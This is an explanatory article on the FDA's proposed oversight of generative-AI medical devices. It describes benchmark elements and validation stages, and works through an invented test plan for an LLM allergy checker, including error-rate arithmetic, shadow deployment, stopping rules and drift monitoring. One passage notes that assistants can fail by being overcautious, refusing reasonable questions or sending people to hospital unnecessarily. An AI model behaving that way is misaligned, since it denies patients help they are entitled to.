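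Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that information can direct action without using words such as "should" or "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. The FDA would also consider whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general facts can end with an instruction. Makers who now rely on careful wording to keep a patient's ibuprofen warning within the FDA's enforcement discretion could have less protection.

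Covington points out that the grid does not show whether a function is a device, how the grid's regions match the existing device classes, or how much evidence each region would need.

### Ten things to benchmark

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach, loosely modelled on how the medical profession examines and supervises doctors. It would begin with benchmarking, or running the device through a large set of prepared tests. Makers would test the product as users receive it, not just the LLM inside it. They would choose from ten elements according to the product's intended use and risk. Innolitics lists the elements, and the examples here apply them to medication assistants.

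| Element | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | A patient reports a swollen face after taking amoxicillin |
| Staying within scope | She asks an allergy assistant for an insulin dose |
| Expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | Her penicillin entry has no reaction |
| Clinical knowledge | The assistant must know that co-amoxiclav contains a penicillin |
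| Gathering and analysing information | It must ask what happened when she last took penicillin |
| Calculation and measurement | It must adjust a dose for weak kidneys |
| Communication | A patient with limited reading skills must understand the warning |
| Robustness and reproducibility | The same record arrives with its pages in a different order |
| Performance across patient groups | Patients speak with different accents or dialects |
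| Agentic skills, such as planning and using tools | It must get the nurse's approval before messaging the doctor |

An assistant can fail some of these tests by being too cautious. The FDA would fault it for refusing reasonable questions or sending people to hospital unnecessarily. A maker would not need every element, since dose calculations, for example, would be irrelevant to a product that only checks allergies.

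Makers would set the scoring rules and pass marks in advance, and the people scoring the answers should be independent of both the maker and the LLM's developer. Another LLM could do the scoring if it were equally independent. Innolitics recommends checking the scoring LLM against a sample scored by people. This check is essential here because two LLMs can overlook the same allergy.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

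Benchmarks may not show how a product performs in real care. The FDA therefore describes five ways of confirming the results, in rising order of rigour and patient exposure:

1. **Retrospective evaluation** runs the device on records from past patients.
2. **Shadow deployment** runs it on live cases but keeps its outputs out of patient care.
3. **Standardised patient interactions** use trained actors, who could test whether an assistant asks about non-prescription painkillers.
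4. **Clinician adjudication** has clinicians judge its outputs on real cases, sometimes without knowing which came from the device.
5. **A prospective study** follows patients as they or their clinicians use the device, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. For a nurse's allergy checker, tests on past records and a shadow deployment could provide most of the evidence, since the nurse can check the warning against its source. An app that warns patients directly also needs at least tests with actors playing patients, because much of the risk comes from what patients leave out and how they interpret the reply.

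Open-ended answers often have no single correct version, so the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". Digital Health Insights says it is unclear how an average-clinician standard would fit with legal liability, or whether it would satisfy patients. That standard is also too low for allergy checks. Clinicians miss many problems, but even a simple rule-based checker should catch every penicillin conflict in correctly entered records.

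### Should monitoring replace some testing before launch?

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at launch if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards. The maker might repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and check for drift (a decline in performance as patients, records or software change).

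Innolitics strongly supports this trade. It argues that a study before launch measures only one version of a product in one group of people, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. It also argues that monitoring finds failures nobody predicted. Innolitics is right about the limits of early studies, but it sells regulatory and engineering services to companies that would benefit from the change.

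But monitoring finds a failure only after patients have been exposed to it. That may be acceptable for a badly worded summary that a nurse will notice and correct. It is much harder to justify for a missed allergy, because the nurse sees no warning and has nothing to report. If the patient develops a rash a week later, her doctor may never learn that an AI assistant had checked the prescription.

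The FDA may not accept lighter testing before launch in exchange for monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to accept it in practice. Healthcare Dive reports that AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, opposed universal monitoring requirements in response to an earlier FDA request, preferring the existing quality rules and a risk-based approach. Lighter testing before launch would be hard to defend without compulsory monitoring.

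### What the commenters disagree about

The FDA had received more than 500 comments when RAPS's *GenAI* reported on them. The commenters disagree about which products are risky, how to test them and who should be responsible for mistakes.

**Patients as users.** According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk because patients may be less able to judge an answer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, opposes any such presumption in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It wants the FDA to look at what happens between the output and the clinical action. A tool that gives a patient questions for her next appointment is less dangerous than one that tells her to change her medicine now.

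The Chamber's test is sensible, but it would still treat many patient tools as higher risk. When the invented patient reads a warning about apixaban on her phone, usually nobody else checks it before she decides whether to take the tablet. The FDA could ask whether the user has the time, knowledge and information to catch a mistake. It could then treat the two tools in the Chamber's example differently without assuming that all patient software is equally risky.

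**Competency as a standard.** According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA cites two studies that describe generative AI as too broad, adaptive and opaque for current device rules and recommend regulating it along the lines of medical training. The Chamber objects that "competency" implies a general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks under defined conditions. Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that makers already do, and doubts that new names will help. She also points out that the FDA has not explained how makers should write the design requirements that would set their pass marks.

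The Chamber is right that relying on a general score is dangerous. A doctor who passes an examination can usually apply the same knowledge on a busy ward, but the *RxEval* tests found that an LLM may identify amoxicillin as a penicillin and still miss a penicillin allergy in a long record. The two sides are closer in practice than their language suggests, because the FDA would choose the ten elements to suit each product's intended use.

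Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. States license doctors, so a federal examination for software could overlap with the states' authority.

**Responsibility for errors.** Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Hall Render advises organisations that use the tools to plan for local validation, staff training, clinical oversight and incident reporting.

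Both positions make sense if each party is responsible for what it controls. Only the developer can find out why its LLM missed a sentence about hives. But if the home-care agency turned off the feed of hospital letters, the LLM never received the sentence, and the agency should be responsible. A nurse is responsible for ignoring a clear warning she read, though much less so if it came after dozens of false alarms that day. The FDA can divide monitoring duties, but courts will still decide who pays an injured patient.

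### Planning a test of an allergy checker

Suppose a vendor wants to sell the example patient's home-care agency an assistant that checks new prescriptions against allergy records. An LLM finds allergies in the notes and letters, a fixed rule compares them with the new medicine, and the nurse sees the result. The plan and its numbers are invented, and no regulator has approved them.

The vendor first writes down the task: "When a prescriber orders a new medicine for an adult receiving home care, warn the visiting nurse if it conflicts with an allergy in the available records, and show the source." The assistant must not choose another drug, decide whether an allergy is real or advise the patient. It does not check drug interactions, which would need their own tests.

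The vendor also has to define a true conflict, which here is a case where the nurse should ask about the allergy before the first dose. Two pharmacists judge each case separately and a third settles disagreements, all without seeing the assistant's answer. They also telephone some of the patients, because the pharmacists and the assistant could otherwise miss the same unrecorded allergy. By this definition, amoxicillin conflicts with the invented patient's penicillin label even though she may not be allergic, because the nurse should still ask.

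### Building the test records

The test needs real records, which are messier than invented ones, plus some invented records for rare problems. These are examples of what the vendor should include:

| Test record | New medicine | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy list contains "penicillin", with no reaction | Amoxicillin | Warn, and state that the reaction is unknown |
| Allergy list is empty, but an old letter mentions hives after amoxicillin | Co-amoxiclav | Warn, and show the sentence |
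| Hospital records anaphylaxis to penicillin; family doctor records no allergies | Amoxicillin | Warn, and show both entries |
| Penicillin label remains on the list after a negative allergy test | Amoxicillin | Show the label and the test result, and ask the nurse to check with the doctor |
| Allergy list fails to load | Any medicine | State that the check could not be completed |
| Notes mention the patient's daughter's penicillin allergy | Amoxicillin | Do not warn |
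| Allergy list contains "penicillin" | Metformin | Do not warn |

Testing how the assistant handles an allergy list that fails to load is especially important, because an empty list can mean that the patient has no allergies, that nobody asked about them, or that the connection broke. If the assistant treats all three as "no allergies", it will reassure the nurse in the last two cases, when it should warn that the patient's allergies are unknown.

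The vendor should split the records by patient, so that nobody whose notes were used to develop the assistant appears in the final test. It should also keep the test set private. The FDA warns that publicly available tests may have been included in an LLM's training data, in which case a high score could come from memorization.

### What do 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity mean for a nurse?

Sensitivity is the share of true conflicts that produce a warning. Specificity is the share of orders without a conflict that correctly produce no warning. Suppose 2% of 10,000 new orders contain a true conflict, and an early version of the assistant has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

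| | True conflict | No conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 190 | 980 | 1,170 |
| No warning | 10 | 8,820 | 8,830 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 1,170 warnings, about 16%, are correct. If each false warning takes two minutes to dismiss, the nurses spend almost 33 hours on them.

The assistant gives the right result for 9,010 of the 10,000 orders, so the vendor could advertise "90% accuracy". But software that never warned anyone would be right 98% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure when conflicts are rare. The vendor could also truthfully say that "no conflict" messages are 99.9% reliable, even though the assistant misses one conflict in 20.

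Raising the sensitivity would prevent some missed allergies but would hardly change the share of warnings that are right. Reducing false alarms makes much more difference:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True warnings | False warnings | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 190 | 980 | 16% |
| 99% | 90% | 198 | 980 | 17% |
| 95% | 98% | 190 | 196 | 49% |
| 95% | 99% | 190 | 98 | 66% |

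The share also falls when conflicts are rarer, so the agency should ask the vendor what the share would be at the conflict rate among the agency's own patients.

### How many cases are enough?

Missing a recorded anaphylactic reaction is much worse than missing a mild rash, so the vendor sets separate thresholds. The assistant must find at least 95% of all conflicts, with at least 98% specificity. It must also find every conflict in 300 cases where the record describes a severe reaction.

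A perfect score on those 300 cases would show, with 95% confidence, only that the assistant's true miss rate is below about 1%. An assistant with a 1% miss rate would still have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing none of them. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this limit, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a miss.

If the assistant misses one of the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%. After fixing the error, the vendor should test the assistant on new cases rather than repeat the same test, because the developers now know the answer to the one it missed.

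The cases must also be independent. Ten versions of one patient's letter test whether the assistant can handle different wording, but they do not count as ten patients. If 2% of ordinary orders contain a conflict, the vendor would need about 15,000 orders to find 300 conflicts, and far more to find 300 severe ones. It will therefore have to search specifically for patients with conflicts, then use ordinary orders to estimate how often the assistant raises false alarms.

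### Repeated runs and different patients

An LLM can give different answers for the same record, so the vendor runs each case ten times. For severe reactions, the vendor counts a case as missed if any of the ten runs misses it.

Repeating a test also shows whether the assistant misses the same conflicts every time or misses them at random. An assistant that cannot read scanned letters, for example, might always miss the same 5% of conflicts. Running it twice would not help, so its maker would have to fix how it reads those letters. Another assistant might have a 5% chance of missing any given conflict. Running that one twice and warning if either run finds a conflict would cut its misses to about 0.25%, though it would also add false alarms.

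Average results can hide a failure in one group. Suppose the assistant misses 4 of 270 conflicts in records written in English and 6 of 30 in records translated from Spanish. Its overall miss rate is 3.3%, but its miss rate for the translated records is 20%. The vendor should also compare results by age, sex, ethnicity, number of medicines and source of records. Each group needs enough patients, because a system with a true miss rate of almost 10% could still show no misses among 30 patients.

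The vendor also needs to test how nurses use the assistant by having at least 15 of them work through simulated visits in which some warnings are wrong and some are missing. If most of them stop asking patients about allergies when the screen shows no conflict, the assistant could make care worse even if it passed every other test.

### Running it in the shadows

The assistant next runs for three months on 10,000 live orders from several home-care agencies. Nurses continue their normal checks and do not see its output. The live run exposes problems that prepared records can hide, such as a slow connection, a new type of discharge letter or an order that arrives after the nurse has left.

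Pharmacists review every warning, but reviewing every order without one would take a lot of time. A small random sample would not help much. If the assistant now has 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, it gives no warning for 9,614 orders, 10 of which contain a missed conflict. A random sample of 500 of these orders would have about a 60% chance of including none of the 10. The pharmacists should concentrate on the orders more likely to contain a missed conflict, such as antibiotics for patients whose notes mention a reaction. They should also review a smaller random sample to catch unexpected problems.

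The shadow run may also reveal that a real patient is about to receive a dangerous drug, and it would be wrong to stay silent to protect the experiment. The plan therefore has a pharmacist outside the care team check severe warnings the same day. If the pharmacist confirms the danger from the original record, they call the nurse. The researchers record the intervention and analyse that case separately.

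The Chamber has asked the FDA for examples of when evidence from a shadow deployment is reliable enough to support a device application. Such examples would help because a shadow deployment can measure what the assistant finds but not how nurses respond to it.

### A supervised launch

Ten nurses then begin to use the assistant. The existing allergy checker stays on, and a pharmacist reviews every warning and every new antibiotic order before the first dose. The vendor and the agency agree in advance when to stop:

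| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| It misses a recorded severe reaction | Switch it off for all patients and investigate |
| It reports "no conflict" after the allergy list failed to load | Switch it off for all patients and fix the fault |
| Fewer than 30% of warnings are right over four weeks | Stop adding nurses and find the cause |
| Nurses dismiss three confirmed conflicts in a month | Pause, then review the screen and the training |
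| The LLM's supplier changes the model without notice | Return to the tested version or switch the assistant off |

The agency's clinical lead must be able to switch the assistant off without the vendor's permission, and nurses must know how to work without it. If the launch reaches 1,000 orders without meeting a rule for stopping it, the agency can add more nurses. At a conflict rate of 2%, though, those orders will contain only about 20 conflicts, so the supervised launch can expose practical problems quickly but cannot replace the 300 severe cases.

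### Local testing and model updates

A second agency that buys the assistant should test it again with its own records. This test can use a smaller set because it is mainly meant to check the connections and settings. If the assistant misses none of fifty conflict cases, its true miss rate could still be about 6%, but a test of that size should reveal whether the software can read the agency's allergy field. DCB0160 already requires English NHS organisations to assess local risks in this way.

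Updates to the LLM need more attention because the vendor may change the model, or the supplier may change it without telling the vendor. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes. In 2024 it also proposed repeating a test every night to detect unannounced changes.

Before accepting a new model, the vendor should compare it with the old one case by case. If the old model missed five conflicts and the new one misses five different ones, their scores are the same, but five patients who were safe before are now at risk. The vendor should investigate each new failure. It should also regularly add new records to the test set, because developers who repeatedly see results from the same test will gradually tune the assistant to it.

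Hall Render notes that changes to generative AI in an FDA-regulated device are hard to specify fully in a predetermined change control plan. UpDoc's plan already illustrates this problem. The FDA is also considering a voluntary master file, in which an LLM's developer would give the agency confidential details of the model's training data, known failures and update policy. A device maker could refer to that file with the developer's permission but would still have to prove that its own product was safe.

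### Watching for drift

Performance can decline even if nobody changes the software, which is known as drift. A hospital might redesign its discharge letters, or doctors might start prescribing a drug whose name the assistant does not recognise. Lenz points out that the FDA's quality rules require new verification when a maker changes a design, but drift can happen without a design change.

The agency can track figures each month such as how often allergy lists fail to load, how many warnings appear and how many are right. At the rates in the shadow deployment, about 39 of every 1,000 orders would produce a warning. If that fell to 20, fewer patients might have conflicts, or the hospital's allergy data might have stopped arriving. A pharmacist can find out which by checking some of the orders that produced no warning.

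Counting known misses would be too slow. With 95% sensitivity, the assistant misses one conflict in every 1,000 orders, so an agency with 200 new orders a month would expect one miss every five months and might not notice it. Several agencies should therefore combine their results through the vendor, which can detect a pattern that a single agency would mistake for chance.

### Reporting incidents

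Suppose the assistant finds no conflict, the patient takes co-amoxiclav, and an ambulance takes her to hospital with anaphylaxis. If the FDA regulates the assistant as a device, the home health agency must report the serious injury to the maker within ten working days, because the FDA's reporting rules cover "home health care groups" as well as hospitals. If she died, the agency would also have to report to the FDA. The maker normally has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

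The maker must also report some malfunctions that hurt nobody. If the nurse happened to remember the allergy and stopped the first dose, the maker could still have to report the fault, because it would be likely to cause serious injury if it happened again.

These duties do not apply if the warning does not meet the definition of a device. The agency can still send the FDA a voluntary report, but it should not rely on that to warn other customers. The agency's contract should require the vendor to investigate serious errors within a fixed time and tell every agency that uses the same version.

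An investigator will need the records the assistant received, the versions of the software and LLM, the exact message the nurse saw and what she did next. The assistant has to save these at the time of the check, because rerunning the LLM may produce a warning it didn't give the first time.
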